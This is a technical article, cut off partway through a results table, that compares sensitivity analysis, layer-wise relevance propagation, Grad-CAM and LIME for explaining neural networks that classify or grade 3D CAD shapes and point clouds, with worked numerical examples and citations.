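# Sensitivity analysis, LRP, Grad-CAM and LIME compared for neural networks on 3D geometry

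## How neural networks read 3D shapes and what a heatmap explains

Neural networks can classify 3D shapes (chair, bathtub, aeroplane) or grade them (easy or hard for a robot to grip). Engineers train a network on shapes with known labels, and the network then turns the geometry of a new shape into one or more numbers. These numbers don't show which features of the shape led to them. If a network grades a computer-aided design (CAD) part as hard to grip, a designer who wants to improve it needs to know which feature led to that grade, such as a curved flange or a row of holes where the gripper needs a flat face.

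Sensitivity analysis, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Grad-CAM and LIME all produce a heatmap, which colours the shape by importance. Most work with these methods concerns photographs, but *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Schönhof, Werner and colleagues, 2021) applies all four to networks that grade CAD parts. What a heatmap can show depends first on how the shape is represented in the network's input.

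### Voxel grids and 3D convolution

CAD programs store a part as exact mathematical surfaces, which a standard neural network cannot take as input. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (2026) describes the usual conversion. Software first approximates the surfaces with a mesh of small triangles, then lays a regular grid of cubes over the mesh. Each cube is a voxel, the 3D counterpart of a pixel, and has the value 1 if it is filled and 0 if it is empty. Some networks work on the mesh itself, which also records how the triangles connect.

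Doubling the number of voxels along each edge of a grid multiplies the total by eight. *OctNet* (Riegler, Ulusoy and Geiger, 2016) explains that early 3D networks used only about 30 voxels per edge, or 27,000 in all, because of this growth. For a part 300 mm long, each voxel in such a grid is 10 mm wide. A 4 mm screw hole can be lost when the part is converted to voxels, and a heatmap computed afterwards cannot show it.

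A convolutional network processes the grid with filters. A filter is a small block of weights, for instance 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them. The network slides the block through the grid, multiplies each weight by the voxel value under it and adds up the products. For a filter of this size the output at position (i, j, k) is

out(i, j, k) = Σ W(l, m, n) · in(i − l + 1, j − m + 1, k − n + 1),

where l, m and n each run from 0 to 2. The outputs at all positions together form a feature map. Take a filter with nine weights of +1 in one outer layer, nine of −1 in the opposite layer and zeros between them. Deep inside solid material it gives 9 − 9 = 0, and in empty space it also gives 0. At a flat face parallel to those layers it gives 9 or −9, depending on which side is solid. This filter detects faces, and training produces many filters of this general kind without anyone designing them.

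Between convolutions, pooling shrinks the feature maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 × 2 block. Three such steps reduce a grid from 32 voxels per edge to 4, so each remaining cell corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 × 8 input voxels. Later layers respond to larger arrangements, such as a leg joined to a seat, but locate them only coarsely. The last layers combine the feature maps into one score per class.

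### Point clouds, PointNet and critical points

A point cloud stores a shape as a list of surface points, each with x, y and z coordinates. Laser scanners produce point clouds directly, and software can sample them from a mesh. The order of the points does not affect the shape, so a network should give the same output for every ordering.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, achieved this with a simple design. One small network, h, processes each point separately and outputs K numbers for it, one per channel. Max pooling then keeps, for every channel, the largest value that any point reached. A final network, γ, turns these K maxima into class scores:

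f(S) = γ( max of h(x) over all points x in S ).

Max pooling gives the same result whatever order the points are in, so the network's output doesn't depend on their order either. On ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, an ordinary network that took the unsorted list of points as input classified 24.2% of the test shapes correctly. Sorting the points first raised this to 45.0%, and the shared network with max pooling reached 87.1%.

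Max pooling has a consequence that matters for every heatmap on a PointNet. Suppose a cloud has four points and the network has two channels:

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Maximum | 0.9 (from A) | 0.7 (from B) |

If the final network computes twice the first maximum plus the second, the score is 2 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.5. Deleting C and D changes neither maximum, so the score stays the same. Moving D slightly also has no effect, as long as its values stay below 0.9 in the first channel and 0.7 in the second. A and B are the critical points because each supplies the maximum in at least one channel, and together they determine the output.

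However, another point can partly replace an influential one. If A is deleted, D supplies the maximum in channel 1 and the score falls only to 2.3. Deleting D as well lowers the score by another 0.8, to 1.5, although deleting D alone has no effect. A single number per point cannot show that D's effect depends on whether A is present.

Qi and colleagues proved that a cloud has at most K critical points, where K is the number of channels. Their network has 1,024 channels and they sampled 1,024 points per shape, so the bound alone allows every point to be critical. In practice one point often supplies the maximum in many channels, which leaves fewer critical points, and the ones they plotted trace a rough skeleton of the object. This makes PointNet's accuracy much less sensitive to missing points. When Qi and colleagues removed half the points at random, PointNet lost 3.7 percentage points,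 while VoxNet, a convolutional network on a 32 × 32 × 32 voxel grid, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

The four-point example fits the basic version of PointNet exactly. The full version adds two sub-networks that align the points and their features before the main pooling. Each sub-network does its own pooling over all the points, so a point that supplies no maximum in the main pooling can still affect the output through the alignment.

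### What an attribution map contains

An attribution map is the set of numbers behind a heatmap: one number for each voxel or point, measuring how much it matters to one output of the network. That output is the explained score, a single number, usually the score of one class. "Matters" has no meaning until a method supplies one, and each of the four methods supplies a different one:

- Sensitivity analysis: how fast would the score change if this voxel value or this coordinate changed slightly?
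- LRP: what share of the score falls to this voxel or point when one divides the score backwards through the network, layer by layer?
- Grad-CAM: in which regions of the shape did the filters that favour this class respond?
- LIME: how much does the presence of this piece add to the score, according to a simple model fitted to many trials with pieces removed?

Several of these questions involve an absent piece, and absence needs a definition. The baseline is the value or operation that stands for "this part is absent". Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, show its role with a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. The contribution of input i is

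Rᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ),

where x̃ᵢ is the baseline value. Sensitivity analysis would use wᵢ alone.

For example, a voxel inside a drilled hole is empty, so xᵢ = 0. If its weight is −3, its sensitivity is also −3, meaning that filling it would lower the score by 3. With an empty grid as the baseline, its contribution is −3 × (0 − 0) = 0, and the hole does not appear on the map. With a filled voxel as the baseline, its contribution is −3 × (0 − 1) = +3, because the score is 3 higher than it would be if the voxel were filled. All three numbers are correct, but a reader who does not know which one the colours represent can draw the wrong conclusion from any of them.

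Point clouds need a different baseline. Setting a point's coordinates to zero moves it to the origin, which usually lies at the centre of the shape, instead of removing it. A method therefore has to represent a point's absence with an operation, such as deleting the point from the list.

### Which number to explain

A classifier first computes one raw score z per class. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

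y_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(zᵢ).

Raw scores of 4 and 2 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Raw scores of 104 and 102 give the same probabilities, because these depend only on the differences between scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two networks can therefore give identical probabilities while the gradients of their raw scores, which can be used to compute heatmaps, differ radically. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier, altered to add the same quantity to every raw score. This quantity depends strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps computed from them do not change, but the maps computed from raw scores become badly distorted.

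Explaining the probability has a cost of its own. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derived how the two kinds of Grad-CAM map relate. Let E_c be the map for the raw score of class c, before Grad-CAM discards negative values, and let p_c be the probability of that class. The map for the probability is then

p_c · Σ p_k (E_c − E_k), summed over all other classes k.

The probability map shows a contrast between classes. A flat top that raises the scores for "table" and "desk" equally appears in the raw-score map for "table" but cancels against "desk" in the probability map. When the network is nearly certain, the probability p_k of every other class is close to zero and the whole probability map fades. In Cai's example, an image network assigned "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the raw-score map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not.

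Advice conflicts on whether to explain raw scores or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend raw scores for Grad-CAM, because of the fading, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path of inputs. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite on images, where the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities and the path methods did better with raw scores. Raw scores remain the more common choice. Neither result comes from 3D networks, so the safest course is to compute both maps for a few shapes and report which score the published maps explain.

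Which class to explain is a separate choice. A map for the predicted class explains the network's prediction, right or wrong. When an image network misclassified a tiger shark as a hammerhead, Cai found that the "hammerhead" map concentrated on the tail, a useful clue to the error. A map for the true class shows the evidence the network had for the right answer. For a misclassified shape, the two maps together are more informative than either alone.

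Choosing which score to explain takes more care when a network outputs grades instead of categories. The gripping network of Schönhof and colleagues has 11 output neurons, ordered from low to high grade, and they explained the output of the most active one. This addresses why the part received that grade, but a designer more likely wants to know why the grade is low and not high. The difference between a low-grade and a high-grade output is a better score to explain for that question.

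When a network outputs one continuous number, such as a predicted cost, Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user must specify a reference value. They give the example of an auction with bids of 1,100 and 900. Both bidders contribute about equally to the selling price when it is measured from zero, but only the first contributes when it is measured from a reserve price of 1,000. Similarly, a heatmap explaining why a part costs 1,200 euros could spread over its whole body, while one explaining why it costs 1,200 rather than the usual 1,000 might highlight a single undercut. Subtracting 1,000 from the network's output is not enough to produce the second heatmap, because subtracting a constant leaves all gradients unchanged. For LRP, Letzgus and colleagues either retrain the network around the reference value or rewrite its last layers.

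The sign of a change also means something different for continuous outputs. Removing important evidence for a class should lower that class's score. But removing an important feature can raise or lower a predicted cost, as *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark of explanation methods, notes, and neither direction means that the prediction got worse.

### What changes from images to shapes

Unlike the pixels of a photograph, which all have a colour, most voxels in a typical grid are empty. If a cube spans a grid of 30 voxels per edge and only its surface counts as filled, about 19% of the voxels hold a 1. At 128 voxels per edge, the share is under 5%. *FPNN* (Li, Pirk and colleagues, 2016) describes the same decline for real shapes as resolution increases.

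Empty voxels are inputs too, and the network has a gradient for each of them. Gupta, Watson and Yin (2020), in *3D Point Cloud Feature Explanations Using Gradient-Based Methods*, found that plain gradient maps of a voxel network were noisy and placed much of the importance in empty space. They cleaned the maps by multiplying each gradient by the voxel's value. This is reasonable for noise around the object, but it also sets the importance of every voxel in a hole, slot or recess to zero, and these are often the decisive features of mechanical parts. A point cloud has no points inside a hole, so a heatmap can only highlight the points around its rim.

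3D shapes usually have no colour or texture. Image versions of LIME use colour to divide a picture into pieces to remove, so on bare geometry the user has to find another way to divide the shape. A good image heatmap also separates the object from its background, but *InfoCons* (2025) observes that a point cloud of a single object has no such boundary. A heatmap that covers the whole object therefore gives the user almost no information.

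Points have no order, so point 17 in one cloud does not correspond to point 17 in another, even when both sample the same part. To average or compare heatmaps, the user must first match points by position. Each point also has three coordinates, and so three gradient values, which the user must combine into one number before colouring the point.

3D heatmaps are also hard to display. A reader sees all of an image heatmap at once, but on a solid object the near surfaces hide the far ones and the outer voxels hide the inner ones. An important recess on the underside, for example, is invisible from above. Cross-sections, transparency and several viewpoints help, though a transparency threshold hides any values below it.

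### The intended task

Designers use heatmaps to improve a part. Developers use them to check the network, especially whether it has learned the intended task. It has done so if its output relies on the features that the label is about, not merely on features that predict the label in the data. For gripping, these features are the surfaces that a gripper can hold and their size, spacing and orientation.

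Suppose all the hard-to-grip parts in a training set, and no others, have a small registration tab because they came from one supplier. A network could grade every part correctly from the tab alone. It would also pass a test on new parts from the same sources, where the tab still predicts the label, so its accuracy there would not reveal this shortcut. A heatmap might reveal it, if the heatmap reflects what the network computes. Deletion tests and other checks can examine whether it does.

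The developer must also know which features determine the label, and can't learn this from the network. Holes leave a suction gripper less surface to seal against, so they may be a valid basis for grading parts for suction grippers. For a gripper with two parallel jaws, holes may just happen to be common among the hard-to-grip parts in the data set, yet the heatmap could look identical.

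## Sensitivity analysis: which small changes would move the score

Sensitivity analysis is the oldest of the four methods. Schönhof and colleagues trace it to research in the 1960s on how disturbances of inputs and weights made self-learning systems misclassify. The method uses the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the explained score f changes with the input value xᵢ. The derivatives for all inputs together form the gradient, ∇f. Schönhof and colleagues square each derivative to get the attribution map:

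Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)².

The computation has four steps:

1. Run the shape through the network and keep the intermediate values of every layer.
2. Choose the score to explain.
3. Starting from that score, apply the chain rule backwards, layer by layer, down to the input values.
4. Combine the derivatives that belong together. A voxel has one input value, so squaring its derivative is enough. A point has three coordinates, so one adds up its three squared derivatives.

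A single backward pass gives all the derivatives, however many inputs there are. In *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) measured times of 6 to 15 milliseconds on four point-cloud networks.

If a grid has three voxels with derivatives 2, −3 and 1, the map contains their squares, 4, 9 and 1. These sum to 14, the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇f‖². The total measures how steeply the score changes around this shape, not how high the score is. Adding 100 to the score of every possible shape would not change the map.

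### What squaring removes

Squaring discards the sign of each derivative, which on a voxel grid distinguishes adding material from removing it:

| Voxel | Positive derivative | Negative derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Adding material raises the score | Adding material lowers the score |
| Filled | Removing material lowers the score | Removing material raises the score |

Squaring the derivative removes its sign, so empty and filled voxels with positive or negative derivatives can all have the same colour. A designer who wants to raise the score needs to find the empty voxels with a positive derivative and the filled ones with a negative derivative, but the squared map does not distinguish them from the others. Schönhof and colleagues describe regions of positive and negative influence in their captions, but squared values cannot show that difference. Anyone reproducing such maps should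 state whether the colours stand for the derivative or its square.

A signed map is also easier to test. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of strengthening a low-pressure system that the gradient highlights, then checking whether the predicted wind speed rises, as it physically should. For a CAD part, one could thicken a wall where the signed map is positive and run the network again.

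Squaring exaggerates contrast too. A derivative three times as large as its neighbour becomes nine times as large on the map, so a few voxels can take up most of the colour scale.

### A slope is not a reason

A derivative describes the score's response to a small change. It does not explain why the score is high in the first place, a limitation that Schönhof and colleagues acknowledge. A function of two inputs shows how far apart these two things can be:

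f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a network's score is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ show whether each of two flat faces of a part is present (1) or absent (0). With both present, the expression in brackets is −1, so ReLU gives 0 and the score is 1. Reducing x₁ to 0.99 changes the expression to −0.99, and the score is still 1. The same is true for x₂, so both derivatives are zero and the sensitivity map is blank.

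Removing either face completely also leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The score depends entirely on these two faces, yet its slope with respect to each is zero because the other is enough to keep it at 1. This effect, called saturation, occurs when the input contains more evidence than is needed for the full score, so small changes no longer affect it.

Saturation is a practical problem for the gripping task. A part with several good gripping faces could get a high grade while its map shows almost nothing on those faces. A blank region can mean that the network doesn't use it or that the part provides more evidence than a high score requires. To tell the two apart, the user has to remove whole features, alone and together, and recompute the score.

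### Voxels that cannot change slightly

The derivative at an empty voxel describes how the score would change if that voxel became, say, 1% full. If the network was trained only on zeros and ones, its response to such a value may not resemble its response to a filled voxel.

For instance, suppose an empty voxel v affects the score through the term ReLU(0.2 − v). At v = 0 the term's derivative is −1, which suggests that filling the voxel would lower the score by 1. Filling it lowers the score by only 0.2, because the term starts at 0.2 and cannot fall below zero. The derivative can also underestimate the effect. The term ReLU(v − 0.5) has a derivative of zero at v = 0, although filling the voxel raises the score by 0.5.

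Checking this takes little computation. A grid with 32 voxels per edge has 32,768 voxels, but a user can flip only the hundred with the largest derivatives, one at a time, and run the network after each flip. Each result still concerns a single cube of material, often floating in space or missing from the middle of a wall. Designers change ribs, holes and faces, which span many voxels, and the combined effect of changing those voxels can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

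### Points that move

Coordinates change continuously, so the derivative has a more natural meaning on a point cloud. The three derivatives for each point form a vector that gives the direction in which moving the point raises the score fastest.

Part of this movement may not change the shape. If a point on a horizontal face has the gradient (0.3, 0, 0.4), its value on the map is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Moving the point along the vertical component, 0.4, would raise the surface there. Moving it along the horizontal component, 0.3, would slide it along the face, which changes where the software sampled the surface but not the surface itself. Splitting the gradient into these two directions before colouring the map would separate sensitivity to geometry from sensitivity to sampling.

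In a basic PointNet, only critical points receive a gradient, so C and D in the four-point example have zero gradient. Levi and Gilboa proved that if a cloud has more points (N) than the network has channels (F), at least N − F points have zero gradient. With 2,048 points and 1,024 channels, that is at least half the cloud. Their proof assumes that each point's features depend on that point alone, which is not true in the full PointNet because of its alignment sub-networks.

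DGCNN, a network that combines each point's features with those of its neighbours, showed the same pattern more mildly. On an aeroplane, points at the base of the wing had low gradients, and values along the wing's edge changed abruptly from point to point. A reader could mistake these jumps for fine detail in the shape.

Levi and Gilboa propose a different measure, the sum of the absolute values of a point's features just before pooling. This ranks even points that have no gradient and gives a smoother map. But the formula does not include the score being explained, so the map is the same for "chair" and "table". The measure estimates how much a point could contribute, and cannot replace a gradient for explaining one particular output.

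### Early results: edges, corners and missing points

Gupta and colleagues computed gradient maps for a voxel network and for PointNet++, which applies the PointNet design repeatedly to small neighbourhoods. On the point clouds, values were high at edges and corners and low on flat surfaces. A variant that passes only positive gradients backwards through each ReLU highlighted the stand of a television and the tap of a bathtub.

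Gupta and colleagues concluded that flat surfaces contribute less to the classification, but the gradients do not establish this. A flat face has many similar points, and when one moves, its neighbours can supply nearly the same features. The score may therefore barely change, even if it would fall sharply without the whole face. This is saturation again, and it matters for mechanical parts because the gripper may need a flat face. Gupta and colleagues judged the maps by eye and left systematic measurement to future work.

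Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, had already tried to measure the effect of a missing point. They worked with the loss L, an error measure that rises as the probability of the true class falls. Deleting a point is an all-or-nothing operation without a derivative, so they approximated it by moving the point towards the centre of the cloud, on the assumption that points there carry no information about the shape. If rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre, its importance is

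sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α),

with α = 1 in their experiments. A positive value means that moving the point inwards raises the loss.

If a point two units above the centre has loss derivatives (0.1, 0, −0.3), moving it outwards lowers the loss by 0.3 per unit, so ∂L/∂r = −0.3 and the importance is 0.3 × 2² = 1.2. The sideways derivative of 0.1 doesn't affect the result. At a distance of one unit, the same derivatives would give an importance of only 0.3, because the formula deliberately gives more weight to points farther from the centre.

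To check the approximation, Zheng and colleagues made two versions of thousands of 1,024-point clouds, one with 100 points deleted and one with those points moved to the centre. PointNet classified both versions the same way in more than 95% of pairs. This supports moving points all the way to the centre as a substitute for deletion, but it does not show that the slope at the start of the move predicts the effect of the whole move, which the formula assumes.

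A deletion test on ModelNet40 gave more direct evidence. The table shows classification accuracy:

| Network | Up to 200 random points removed | 200 highest-scoring points removed | Lowest-scoring points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

Removing the critical points that supplied the most maxima lowered PointNet's accuracy only to 58.1%, so the gradient-based ranking found more damaging points than counting maxima did. Removing points selected on PointNet also lowered the accuracy of the other two networks considerably, which suggests that many of these points matter to the shape and not just to PointNet.

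These numbers overstate how well a single heatmap would perform. For the highest-scoring points, Zheng and colleagues recomputed the map after every five deletions, so 200 deletions used 40 maps. Recomputing reveals points that become important only after others are deleted, like D in the four-point example. The gains in the last column also depend on the true label, which is part of the loss and isn't available to someone classifying an unknown shape.

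The published pseudocode swaps the two cases, so an implementation that follows it deletes the lowest scores where the text and the formula require the highest.

Researchers later used the scores for other tasks. *Object pop-up* (2023), which infers an object's position from the person interacting with it, applied them to a point cloud of the human body. It moves the highest-scoring 1% of points 5% of the way towards the centre, recomputes the gradients and repeats this ten times. The points it moved mark the influential parts of the body.

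### Repairs for noise and saturation

Plain gradients are often noisy because a network with ReLUs consists of many linear pieces, and the derivative jumps where the input crosses from one piece to the next. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input, each with small random disturbances added. In a point cloud, these disturbances shift the points slightly, while in a voxel grid they produce partly filled cells, which raise the problem described above.

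Multiplying the gradient by the input sets the attribution of empty voxels to zero, but it does not fix saturation. In the example with two faces, each input is 1 and each gradient is 0, so both products are 0.

Integrated gradients do repair it. The method starts from a baseline x̃, such as an empty grid, moves in a straight line to the actual input x and averages the gradients on the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

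In the two-face example, both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Each face therefore receives 0.5, and the two values add up to the difference in score between the part with both faces and the part with neither.

Gupta and colleagues used 50 steps along the path and got their clearest point-cloud maps this way. The baseline still limits what the map can show. If it is an empty grid, the map can't show holes, as in the linear model. For a point cloud, a baseline with all points at the centre produces a path of shrunken copies of the shape, and a network may respond to their size as well as their form.

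### Gradients with an independent right answer

A gradient can describe a network correctly even when the network is wrong about the part. A simulation can supply the true gradient for a physical quantity such as a car's drag, but nobody can calculate it for an expert's gripping grade.

The simplest check, called finite differences, is to change one dimension a little, repeat the simulation and divide the change in the result by the change in the dimension. This takes at least one extra simulation per dimension. The adjoint method instead solves a second set of equations backwards from the result. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) explains that one ordinary solution and one backward solution give the derivatives of the result with respect to every input. The backward pass through a network is the counterpart of this calculation,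 so if a network that predicts drag has learned the physics, its sensitivity map of a car's surface should look like the adjoint map.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives. *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (2026) makes this point about networks that imitate simulations. Suppose a network's output differs from the true value by 0.01 · sin(100x). The error never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative is cos(100x), so the network's derivative can be wrong by as much as 1.

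*Multifidelity Graph Neural Networks for 3D Flow Prediction in Aircraft Design Optimization* (2026) compares such derivatives for three networks that predict the flow around an aircraft. The networks mostly ranked 22 test shapes correctly by lift-to-drag ratio, but their derivatives were less reliable. In two tests, which varied the width of the aircraft's central body and the angle of its elevator, all the networks followed the general trend of the simulation, but their slopes differed from the simulation's finite differences. A network that combined simulations of different accuracy came closer than one trained on a single kind. The comparison is qualitative and covers only two design parameters, not the whole surface. The networks' derivatives generally agreed with finite differences of their own outputs, so the backward pass was correct and the remaining disagreement with the simulation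 came from what the networks had learned.

A network's gradient can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. *Differentiable Surrogate for Detector Simulation and Design with Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a network that imitates a particle detector by comparing its gradients for two detector dimensions with finite differences from the simulation. Extra training on gradient alignment improved the agreement at several particle energies, but some signs remained reversed at low and high energies. A designer who followed a reversed gradient could enlarge a dimension that, according to the simulation, should be reduced.

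For cars, the available evidence is less direct. *Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (Jacob, Mrosek and colleagues, 2025) tested two drag predictors on real car designs from Volkswagen. Their average errors were 2.3 and 3.8 drag counts, where a count is a thousandth of the drag coefficient. Both correctly predicted whether a design had more or less drag than the baseline car in about 77% of cases, so the smaller average error brought no clear advantage in predicting the direction of change. These were whole design changes, so the result is only weak evidence about the gradient at any one point on the surface.

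*Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) trained a drag network on 836 simulated cars and used its gradients to modify 100 others. Existing optimisation methods produced surface artefacts, over-smoothed bodies and cars whose wheels disappeared, although simulations confirmed that the optimisation reduced physical drag. A gradient can thus point towards lower drag and still be useless as design advice, because the network's score does not require the shape to remain a car.

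Training a network on derivatives as well as values makes its derivatives more accurate. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (Gong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with identical architectures, trained with and without derivatives from the adjoint method. One task was to shape the top edge of a two-dimensional region, described by 11 numbers, so that the flow through the bottom matched a target. On 1,024 test cases, averaged over ten training runs, the networks trained with derivatives had consistently lower errors in both values and derivatives. With 512 training examples, they led to designs close to the reference solution, while networks trained on values alone did not produce competitive designs even with 4,096.

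*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) found a similar gap on 117 general optimisation problems. When training included gradients, 70.3% of the networks' proposed steps passed a check against the true objective, compared with 14.8% when training used values alone. Neither experiment involved 3D classifiers, but a classifier trained only on labels is closer to the networks trained without gradients, because its training data contain no information about the correct slope.

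Even simulated sensitivities depend on how the simulation models turbulence. *Adjoint methods for car aerodynamics* compares surface sensitivities from a standard model of time-averaged turbulent flow with those from a model that resolves some of the turbulence. The standard model's sensitivities did not show the benefit of tapering the rear of the car further. A network trained on that model's results could reproduce its adjoint map perfectly and still not show this improvement.

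## Layer-wise relevance propagation: dividing the score among the inputs

LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the score being explained as a fixed amount of relevance and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until every input value has a share. Sensitivity analysis instead measures the slope of the score.

### Passing the score back

Each neuron k adds up weighted activations from the layer before it. Neuron j, with activation a_j, contributes a_j · w_jk to that sum. The basic rule divides the relevance of k in proportion to the contributions:

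R_j = Σ_k ( a_j w_jk / Σ_j a_j w_jk ) · R_k.

Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. As an example, take two filled voxels, x₁ = x₂ = 1, and a network with two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) = 1
- f = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

The score of 5 consists of 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so these are their relevances. The rule then divides each of them between the voxels:

| Voxel | From h₁ | From h₂ | Relevance |
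|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 × 6 = 2 | 3/1 × (−1) = −3 | −1 |
| x₂ | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | −2/1 × (−1) = 2 | 6 |

The two relevances add up to the score, 5. This property is called conservation, and it follows from the rule because the fractions for any neuron k add up to 1, so the layer below receives exactly R_k from it.

Inputs with positive relevance contributed to the score, and those with negative relevance counted against it. An input's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it, because LRP divides the score with every ReLU in its present state, and removing material can change those states. Emptying x₂ lowers the score from 5 to −1, a fall of 6 that matches its relevance. But emptying x₁, which has a relevance of −1, lowers the score to 4 instead of raising it to 6, because h₂ switches off.

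### Where relevance gets lost

Most neurons also add a constant, the bias. If the output neuron above had a bias of 1, the score would be 6, but the voxels would still contribute only 5. If an implementation includes the bias in the denominator, 1 of the 6 is assigned to the bias and the map adds up to 5. Leaving the bias out divides the whole score among the inputs, so the map adds up to 6 even though 1 of that came from the bias.

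The bias can absorb all of the relevance. In the earlier example of a part with two flat faces, the score was 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When both faces are present, the ReLU gives 0 and the whole score of 1 comes from the bias. Both faces receive zero relevance, so the LRP map is blank, as it is with sensitivity analysis.

A second loss comes from the epsilon rule, which adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 10 and −9.9. Their sum is only 0.1, so the basic rule assigns relevances of 100 and −99. With ε = 0.1, the relevances become 50 and −49.5, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Schönhof and colleagues use this rule, so their maps conserve the score only approximately, although they write that LRP loses no relevance.

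### Four steps of code

Schönhof and colleagues implement the rule with automatic differentiation, the same tool that computes gradients. For each layer, starting from the output:

1. Run the layer forward on its stored activations a and add ε, which gives z.
2. Divide the relevance from the layer above by z, which gives s.
3. Compute the gradient of Σ z · s with respect to a, treating s as a constant. This gives c.
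4. Multiply a by c to get the relevance of the layer below.

The gradient in step 3 supplies the weights, so the same code works for dense layers and 3D convolutions. LRP therefore needed no changes for voxel grids.

The published code differs from the published formulas in two ways. It adds ε without matching the sign of z, so a slightly negative z moves closer to zero and the division becomes less stable. It also includes the layer's bias when running the layer forward, while the formula leaves the bias out. Anyone who reuses the code should correct the sign and record the ratio of the map's sum to the score, which shows how much relevance is lost.

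### When LRP is gradient times input

In the example with two voxels, the derivatives of the score are −1 and 6. Multiplied by the inputs, both 1, they equal the relevances. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show why. If one defines the relevance of every neuron as its activation times its derivative, the chain rule becomes

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j).

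For a linear layer, ∂y_j/∂x_i is the weight, so the formula reduces to the basic LRP rule. The formula also holds for an active ReLU, which leaves the value unchanged. The two methods therefore give identical maps for a ReLU network under the basic rule. Each map sums exactly to the score if the network has no biases. Biases make the sum too low or too high, but the maps stay identical as long as the denominator includes the biases.

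On a voxel grid, the basic LRP map is therefore the signed gradient on the filled voxels and blank everywhere else, which is the same calculation Gupta and colleagues used to clean their gradient maps. Schönhof and colleagues say that LRP shows the reasons for a decision, whereas sensitivity analysis shows the effect of changes. For a ReLU network with a very small ε, the only differences are that LRP keeps the gradient's sign instead of squaring the gradient, and blanks the empty voxels. Their claim that LRP maps are stable under small changes does not hold in general, because the gradient can jump when a ReLU switches on or off.

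### Other rules, other maps

LRP is a distinct method only when it uses other rules. The gamma rule increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. The positive-only rule, also written 0+, z⁺ or α1β0, leaves out negative contributions, and the gamma rule approaches it as γ grows. The alpha-beta rule divides the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, then multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts the negative shares multiplied by β, where α − β = 1.

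Suppose a first-layer neuron has relevance 3 and covers three voxels. Voxel A is filled and has weight 4, B is filled and has weight −1, and C lies in a drilled hole and has weight −3. The neuron's sum is 4 − 1 + 0 = 3.

| Rule | A (filled) | B (filled) | C (hole) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Gamma, with γ = 0.25 | 3.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 3 |
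| Positive-only | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

An ε of 1 is far larger than usual and is used here only to make the loss visible. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), a study of image transformers, uses one millionth. According to the paper, a larger γ makes the map less noisy but shifts it towards positive evidence, and conservation holds for every γ.

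Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, measured what these choices do on a task with a known answer. They generated black-and-white images of 65 × 65 pixels containing circular and square frames, and trained a convolutional network to decide which kind covers more area. It classified slightly over 99% of the test images correctly. Compared with a blank image, every pixel of a square frame is evidence for "square" and every pixel of a circular frame is evidence against it. In the examples they show, the LRP maps correlated with this answer as follows:

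| Rule | Correlation |
|---|---|
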